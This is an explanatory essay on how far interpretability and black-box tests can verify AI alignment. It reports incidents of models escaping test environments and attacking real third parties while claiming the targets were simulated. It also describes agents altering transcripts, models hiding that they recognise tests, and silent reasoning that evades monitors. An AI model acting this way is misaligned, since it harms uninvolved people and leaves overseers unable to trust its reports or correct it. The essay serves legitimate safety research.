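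In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Samuel Bowman explained that Anthropic had originally planned a tidier case with three largely independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that Anthropic would notice and stop any attempt. This plan was attractive because if each argument independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 1,000.

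But none of the three arguments was strong enough. Without monitoring, models could already do "a lot of quite scary things", so the argument from incapacity had become dubious. The argument from control required infrastructure that no leading developer fully had. Bowman thought the argument about intentions almost worked, because he was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign aims. But he could not rule out rare failures in which something about a conversation makes a model depart from its normal character and it then has a chance to do damage. If only the first argument failed, the figure in the example would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, or higher if the other two tended to fail together.

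The team instead listed nine pathways by which sabotage might lead to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research, stealing the model's own weights, or interfering with government decisions. It then defended a few dozen smaller claims and explained, in a couple of pages per pathway, why they made that pathway unlikely. The team spent much of the six months asking hundreds of people practical questions, such as who would see a given kind of odd behaviour and how quickly they would respond.

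In 2025, interpretability seems to have played a small part in this. In the original plan, Bowman listed it as possible support for the argument about intentions. In their summary of the finished report, he and his colleagues base the conclusion on the model's capabilities, its behavioural traits and the safeguards around it, and do not mention interpretability. Bowman did say that writing the report could reveal that an interpretability method the company had not prioritised would make part of the argument much stronger.

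Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. They judged from many pieces of evidence that this specific fault was absent, but did not claim to have verified it. Because Bowman worried about rare failures, the claim covers only lasting goals. The overall conclusion is about risk, and a model could pose little risk without being aligned, for example because it is not very capable or because people are watching it closely.

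METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the report with access to unpublished evidence. Both agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman avoids calling the report a safety case in the strict sense. He notes that in other industries the term implies rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics, which AI developers don't have.

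### Objections from safety engineering

Specialists in safety assurance, who work on systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, have a more basic objection. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" and left out much of the method. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers there and elsewhere maintain them from the start of a system's development until it goes out of use. AI developers tend to argue that a finished system is safe because they have looked for problems and found none. The case for an aircraft's safety rests on careful engineering decisions at every stage, as well as on successful test flights.

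Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how people write the arguments. One published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is good enough. Used badly, a safety case can become what the profession calls "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer had already decided. Feakins and colleagues also think an organisation's culture matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand, whereas some AI researchers treat it as relevant mainly for weaker systems.

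Their criticism is aimed at alignment safety cases in general, and it applies less to some parts of the sabotage report than to others. The report considers who would respond to an alarm, as a safety engineer would. The exercise also led Anthropic to change how it trains models, partly to make their written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

The objection does apply to any plan that uses interpretability as a final scan. A developer who finds nothing suspicious in a finished model's features is still arguing from a failure to find problems, even if the search was better. Aerospace engineers can usually say why a stronger rivet makes a wing safer, but AI developers often cannot say how a change to the training data will affect the model's goals. Until they can, evidence from earlier stages will carry less weight, and interpretability may be more useful for working out those effects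 than for inspecting the finished model.

### Models that recognise tests without saying so

Developers rely heavily on tests of behaviour, which become less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and anyone can count these statements. In 2026 Anthropic looked for suspicions that a model had not written down.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers read the model's activations with natural language autoencoders, which describe them in plain English. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because these descriptions contain many false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. Changing the prompt is useful because it doesn't depend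 on the autoencoder being right. If a description suggests that the model finds a scenario contrived, researchers can make the scenario more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes.

These cases support only the weakest kind of claim, that something is present at least sometimes. A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, so recognition is not a fault in itself, but it does undermine other evidence. For example, a tester who counted only the suspicions Opus 4.6 wrote down would have overestimated how natural the tests seemed to it.

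Researchers can go further and try to make the model stop recognising tests. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes Anthropic doing this with a later model. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signs of unspoken recognition and then studied what happened when they suppressed them. The quantity of interest is

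effect = (misbehaviour rate with recognition suppressed) − (misbehaviour rate of the unaltered model)

A large positive effect would mean that the original tests made the model look better than it is. An effect near zero would be reassuring about those tests, but only if the suppression worked and the model had no other way to recognise them.

The subtraction can also mislead, because altering activations may damage a model. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have. A sensible control is to shift the activations equally far in random directions. The subtraction is evidence that recognising the test had suppressed misbehaviour only if it increases misbehaviour more than these random shifts do.

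An earlier Anthropic system card had a section on white-box analysis, which included large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. By November 2026 the company was also publishing a regular measure of evaluation awareness. That month it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. For each transcript in an automated audit of the model's behaviour, an investigator with interpretability tools examined the activations, and a judge then gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readings show no sign of evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more means they link the awareness to a definite choice or action.

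Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong user cheema complains that the system card hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model may notice tests but should act as if the consequences may be real. A model that followed this advice perfectly could recognise every test without making any of them less informative. The 43% figure therefore doesn't show how far readers should discount the audit.

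The effect of test recognition on an audit depends on which tests the model recognises. An audit of 1,000 transcripts that finds no misbehaviour supports a misbehaviour rate below about 0.3%. If the 430 transcripts in which the model recognised the test are a random selection and the auditor discards them, the remaining 570 still support a rate below about 0.53%, which is a modest loss. But recognition is unlikely to be random. An audit might include 50 scenarios in which the model could tamper with its own oversight, and these could be so dramatic that the model recognises all 50 as tests. The audit would then provide almost no evidence about the behaviour that people worry about most, although the overall recognition rate would still be 43%. Recognition rates for each type of scenario would be more useful than the average.

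The scores may also be too low or too high. Transcripts scored 2 to 5 contain weak signs of awareness, or awareness that the readings don't connect to any action, and some may be real cases that the tools missed. The judge may also find connections that don't exist. According to cheema, Anthropic's wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common evaluation awareness was.

The measurement is closest to the second claim on the four-step scale, a rate, but it estimates how often something happens in an audit, not how often a fault occurs in use. The white-box evidence here mainly corrects the black-box evidence and does not replace the audit. It gives developers a reason to trust a clean audit less, or perhaps more if they can show that recognition makes no difference.

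### The UK AISI cybertesting incident

In 2026 developers also had to investigate misbehaviour that affected people outside their companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one incident it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, against people unconnected to the test.

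Establishing that the model had a fault did not require interpretability. The result of nine runs in 43 also gives a rough rate for that task under those conditions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. It is much weaker evidence about a model that has its safeguards on and is doing ordinary work.

To investigate why the incident had happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI ran simulated versions of the original test and asked the model about its limits (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). As in the incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

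This mostly black-box work showed that the behaviour would recur and that the model's stated excuse did not hold up. It did not settle whether Mythos 5 believed the excuse. The model might have concluded, on poor grounds, that nobody real was involved, or some part of its computation might have represented the targets as real while it wrote the opposite in its reasoning. Shah, Irpan and colleagues count only harm that a system causes knowingly as misalignment, so under their definition the answer would determine whether this was misalignment or a mistake. Under the definition used here, it was a fault either way, because nobody intended the model to attack strangers.

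Investigators have reason to look at activations in such a case. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision. His team at Anthropic has put considerable effort into them, including the company's assessments of the AISI incident and of other recent cybersecurity incidents.

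But the tools have done badly at this kind of question before. When Karvonen and colleagues gave AI predictors three tools that read activations, none of them made it easier to predict which change to a prompt would alter a behaviour. Incident investigators have more freedom than those predictors because they can rerun the scenario, change one detail at a time and edit the activations. They can therefore treat a reading as a lead and test it. An activation pattern associated with real people would be interesting, but much more convincing if suppressing it changed how often the model attacked.

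Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. This seems right regardless of what the activations would show, because a model that concludes on poor grounds that its victims are imaginary can do the same when they are real, as this one apparently did.

The incidents also led Anthropic to change its general assessment. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A handful of actions in the outside world had changed the estimate. Evidence for the weakest claim should work this way,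 because a single confirmed fault can undermine many clean tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low for the newer model, but describes such ratings as "ultimately" a matter of vibes, because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement.

### The Hugging Face breach

In another incident, in July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They had no evidence from the models' internals and relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used.

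Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability, and reports the same of OpenAI's 51 pages (*Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026). METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. METR found that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so the transcripts were not entirely reliable evidence.

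Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. That is fair, but nobody knows what a reading would have shown. He also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complex environments. Monitoring the model's written reasoning, a much simpler measure, might have been enough. OpenAI says the system it now uses for this would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach, but that system was not running at the time.

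However good the current tools are, investigators can return to an incident later with better methods if the developer keeps the model's weights and the inputs it received. If nobody can run the model any more, they have only the transcripts. The transcripts were enough to show that the agents had misbehaved, again the weakest of the four claims, but they are weak evidence about what the agents were trying to do.

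### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three methods: fixed sets of tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to uncover misaligned behaviour. None of these is specifically a method for reading a model's internals. OpenAI also discusses whether the tests reflect real use and whether models recognise them as tests.

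OpenAI uses probes on model activations to look for misalignment, at least in internal use, even though its list of methods doesn't single them out. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system for monitoring how OpenAI's models behave inside the company. The probes are the first layer, followed by an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates further, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

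It makes sense to use probes first because they add little computation to running the model. Suppose 10 of a million actions are harmful, and a probe flags 9 of those and 1% of the rest. An AI reviewer then has about 10,000 actions to examine instead of a million. Nearly all of them are false alarms, which would be unworkable if a person had to review each one but is acceptable for a first filter.

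However, if the later layers examine only the actions the probe flags, they will miss the tenth harmful action. The system can therefore find faults, as the first claim says, without showing how often they occur. To estimate a rate, the company would also have to examine a random sample of the actions the probe passed. OpenAI lists audits of internal traffic among its ways of evaluating the system, and such audits could provide this estimate.

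OpenAI also found new kinds of failure through limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured them. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This too supports only the claim that faults existed, but it shows that passing the earlier tests had established little about a model that works for longer than those tests last.

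Outside groups will examine some of this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, announced that researchers from four organisations would work inside the company. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed.

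The fourth organisation, Goodfire, is the one that will analyse model internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. METR's announced access consists of sampling from versions of the model saved during training, along with transcripts and monitoring records. METR, the outside assessor with the broadest question about alignment, will therefore work largely from behaviour, while Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI find and fix problems.

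Apollo's third claim, "No model has attempted subversion in internal use", is the most ambitious of the four. It concerns the absence of one specific fault over a definite period, and is easier to support than a claim about all possible inputs because the period is over and the company has records of it. But someone still has to recognise an attempt in those records, so the third claim depends heavily on the fourth, that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

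### Reasoning that models do not write down

Such reasoning appears to be getting harder to detect in what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's result is about a model's ability to solve a problem silently, and a model with that ability may still write out its steps when it has room to. OpenAI's result is more directly about how much a monitor can learn from the text, but neither result shows that a model is hiding anything.

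Even so, the ability matters for black-box checks. Segerie's proposal to keep models that can plan only in plain English assumes that a model can't work through a complicated plan without writing it out. As models get better at silent reasoning, they can form somewhat more complicated plans that leave no trace in the text.

It also affects how to read the auditing games, in which black-box tools did best. In the experiment on clinical models with planted biases, black-box audits succeeded more often when a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning. If future models mention less in their reasoning, black-box tools may lose much of their advantage. Audits as a whole could then become less likely to find a flaw, because the white-box tools would not have improved.

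Written reasoning can also mislead even when there is plenty of it. Mythos 5 wrote that it believed its targets were simulated, and a monitor that accepted this would have classified a real attack as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like this could make monitoring harder.

A developer may not notice the decline from its monitoring figures alone. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful plans when the model writes them down and 20% when it doesn't, because some are obvious from the model's actions. If models write down 90% of such plans, the monitor catches 87.5% of them. If they write down only half, it catches 57.5%. The number of alarms would fall by about a third even if the number of harmful plans stayed the same, and the developer could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model's behaviour. To tell whether the model had improved or the monitor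 was missing more, the developer would need a measure of harmful plans that does not depend on what the model writes. The need for such a measure is the best current reason to keep improving tools that read activations.

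## What researchers expect interpretability to achieve

People rely largely on the judgement of the researchers who build interpretability tools to predict whether better ones will arrive in time for the models that developers worry about most. Experiments on today's tools cannot settle this. These researchers see many failures that never get into papers, so their opinions are fairly good evidence about what works now, but much weaker evidence about the next ten years. Two of the best-known experts have changed their minds since 2025, in opposite directions, and some of the optimists run or work for companies that would profit if they were right.

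### Amodei's two dates

In 2025 Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He personally bet that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) it would be an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

Amodei was impressed by how quickly the field had progressed. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace how features activate one another, neither of which anyone could do a year earlier. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin.

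Much of the work still remained, by his own figures. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is about 3% of them. Researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the earliest date for his MRI. One of his remedies was to restrict chip exports to China, which he hoped would give democracies a lead of one or two years and let them use part of it for interpretability. That lead would be shorter than the gap between his dates, although he stressed that partial progress helps too.

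About a year remains to meet the 2027 goal. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI agent using the best white-box tool identified planted flaws 44% of the time, and the rate for natural flaws is unknown. Detecting most planted flaws of some kinds might therefore be possible by the deadline, but doing so reliably still seems far off. The goal also doesn't specify which problems count, so whether Anthropic meets it could depend on which ones are included.

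### Nanda's case against high reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that he no longer believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He had previously thought it was, and that it was perhaps the only one. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he wasn't sure how best to define it. He doubted that any current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, would achieve this for systems far more intelligent than people.

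Some of Nanda's reasons concern measurement. The tools make errors, miss some features and misdescribe others. Researchers also have no correct account of how a large model works to check explanations against, so they rely on stand-in measures of varying quality. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns. He guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but he couldn't be sure.

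Proving a negative, such as that a model has no circuit for deception, may be even harder. A researcher who finds no such circuit may have overlooked it, and nobody can say whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. Nanda was more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned. The same asymmetry exists between the first and third claims on the four-step scale.

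He also thought that critics held black-box methods to a stricter standard than interpretability. They correctly point out that a clever model could fake good behaviour, but then turn to interpretability without questioning it as hard. Black-box testers also have some good techniques. They can edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it is not being tested, or put the same question to many copies that cannot coordinate and look for inconsistencies.

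The auditing games have since supported Nanda, because black-box tools did best in the largest of them. But models that behave identically in every available test may still differ inside, as the two maze algorithms do, and interpretability tools could in principle detect the difference. Nanda mostly doubts whether they can do so in practice.

He recommended a portfolio of imperfect methods that make different mistakes. If a black-box audit misses 20% of misaligned models, a probe misses 70%, and their mistakes are independent, the two together miss 14%, so even a poor probe is worth having. Getting the miss rate below 0.1% would take the audit and fifteen such probes, all independent. Real probes on the same model would probably share many of their mistakes.

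One reply is that understanding nearly all of a model could be enough. If researchers understood 99.9% of it, they could build a working system from that part alone. They would not have to prove anything about the other 0.1%, because they would leave it out, along with any deception hidden there. They might then use this system to do research or oversee other models.

Nanda answered that this seemed plausibly helpful, but he doubted anyone could do it. He also thought that researchers currently use "understand" too loosely. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction preserves the exact strength of each feature, which may carry information that the labels leave out, and parts that make sense individually may combine in unexpected ways. A stricter meaning of "understand" might solve these problems, but it would also make 99.9% harder to reach. In a two-layer model, the standard account of induction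 heads recovered 35% of what they contribute.

Nanda made one large exception to his pessimism. If huge numbers of very capable AI systems worked on interpretability, he felt unable to predict what they would find, and he thought such an effort could well happen before superintelligence.

He expressed similar views publicly later that year. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him on the podcast *80,000 Hours*, said he thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". A forum post about the interview, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him as saying he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give "robust guarantees". But he told *80,000 Hours* that he had become "a big convert to probes", and that if developers get the early stages right they can be "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them.

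### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says the team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, whether or not the work looks like mechanistic interpretability. The announcement shows that Nanda and his colleagues were willing to act on the view in his essay, but it does not independently confirm that view, since he was the announcement's first author.

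One reason was the team's disappointment at how little the ambitious work, including its own, had achieved. The other was that real models now showed behaviours that had once been hypothetical. Researchers could study these behaviours, though most existing techniques worked poorly on them.

Sparse autoencoders were the main disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, and a perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but it was unclear how much error was acceptable or what an autoencoder with less error could do. The team learned far more from practical tests, such as comparing autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful requests.

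It now wants each project to have a "proxy task", a measurable task where success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. Its researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a probe, and develop new ones only if those fail.

Their favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them and behaved accordingly. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda pointed out that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones. The result was useful even though it needed very little understanding of the model. It showed that 0% was wrong, but the true rate need not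 be 8%, since the subtraction only partly solved the problem of test recognition.

Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment, and they don't want everyone to stop pursuing them. But their own team appears closer to abandoning strict verification than postponing it. Its leader sees no realistic path to guarantees, and its new projects aim to find faults and correct measurements.

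### Objections to the pragmatic turn

Some readers thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. One asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the impact of their theories before inventing them, while considering only plans likely to work within ten years. On this view, researchers who choose problems by their expected impact will miss the most important discoveries. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that people can reduce the risk substantially without a deep theory of intelligence. Neither side can settle this with famous cases, because no one records how many researchers followed their curiosity and found nothing.

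*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that work of this kind has to meet the extra demands of interpretability while competing with black-box methods that don't, so the projects that survive are those that improve a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the tool may invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for.

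A developer who judged tools only by their AuditBench scores would have had good reason to drop most white-box methods, just as models were getting better at reasoning without writing it out. A proxy task measures how useful a tool is on current models, but most of a tool's value may come from what it can do when other methods stop working.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in an essay that same month. He argued that understanding mechanisms helps most when several hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming. He compared gaining this understanding to switching from print statements to a proper debugger when looking for a bug. He also denied that the field had stalled. His team had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and found much simpler circuits in them than in ordinary models.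 Such models take far more computation to train to the same ability, so the result shows that readable networks are possible, but not whether it would be practical to build a leading model that way.

### Cammarata's case that neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata revived the optimistic case in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early because they misread their first evidence. Cammarata had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He now works at Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools.

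That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Many researchers concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, and that they would need a tool like the sparse autoencoder to untangle a network before studying it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview with Cammarata, reports that he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

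He blames InceptionV1's design for much of what is still hard to interpret in it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he made ordinary improvements to the architecture without changing the network's size or training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car.

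His figures for language models are more surprising. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he and his colleagues looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, which they call its poles.

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
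|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata explains many of the apparent oddities by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's function broadens step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated functions.

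He warns against taking the percentages too seriously, because they depend on how strongly a neuron must activate to count and on what counts as one job. Tools can also mislead. The researchers' tool analyzed only the preceding text, so a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have some unrelated jobs until they noticed that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with the technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, including tests of whether descriptions written by AI agents predict when a neuron activates. They also tested how many neurons a model needs at once, using a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its component networks. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

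Less than three weeks later, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep if its error was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token, which makes its computation harder to follow neuron by neuron.

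Other experts were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

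Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is much less than knowing how a model reaches a decision. If a decision depends on a chain of 20 neurons, and each neuron's description is independently right 90% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 12% of the time. A model with a million neurons also has two million poles, so the unexplained 2% to 4% amounts to 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

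If Cammarata is right, researchers could avoid the errors that sparse autoencoders introduce, which would answer part of Nanda's complaint about measurement. They would still have to prove that something is absent, and average error could rise by 2.9%, for instance, even if a rare behaviour were lost entirely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on leading developers' unpublished designs, though at least some techniques probably do. Cammarata reports similar results on open models with up to trillions of weights, so size alone is probably not an obstacle.

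Goodfire's commercial interest is also a reason to give its forecasts less weight. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest is no reason to disbelieve Goodfire's measurements, which others can repeat on open models.

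### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had also shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

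Lindsey first argues that new interpretability methods are urgently needed. The company needs them now to understand misbehaviour that has already happened, to catch it during training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. It also expects black-box monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had instead emphasised its disappointment with its old methods.

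The team seems to be postponing full understanding rather than giving up on it. It still plans basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction and no longer mainly by reverse-engineering networks. Needing a tool urgently doesn't show that the slower plan would have failed. But if models keep getting larger in the meantime, full understanding may be harder to achieve when the team returns to it.

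The new priorities may fit Amodei's 2027 goal better than the old ones did. The window of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and a tool can detect most problems without anyone fully understanding the model. Strict verification requires that full understanding. Neither of these two teams, which are among the largest in the field, now has strict verification as a near-term aim.

### What AI researchers said about 2028

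In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able "to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". They defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision was right. Only 20% of those who answered thought this was more likely than not.

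Eric Ho, Goodfire's founder, is far more optimistic. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he predicts that researchers will have fully decoded neural networks by 2028.

The survey question concerns users and the system's own explanations, so it is not quite about interpretability in the sense used here. A respondent could consistently answer "unlikely" and still expect developers with access to the weights to learn the true reasons. The answers also provide little evidence about verification, because knowing the true reasons for one choice would not show how a system chooses in general. Most of the respondents were not interpretability specialists, and they answered before researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to the largest models.

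In the same survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did. The question covered safety research as a whole, so someone who agreed might have wanted better black-box tests, better training methods or better tools for reading activations.
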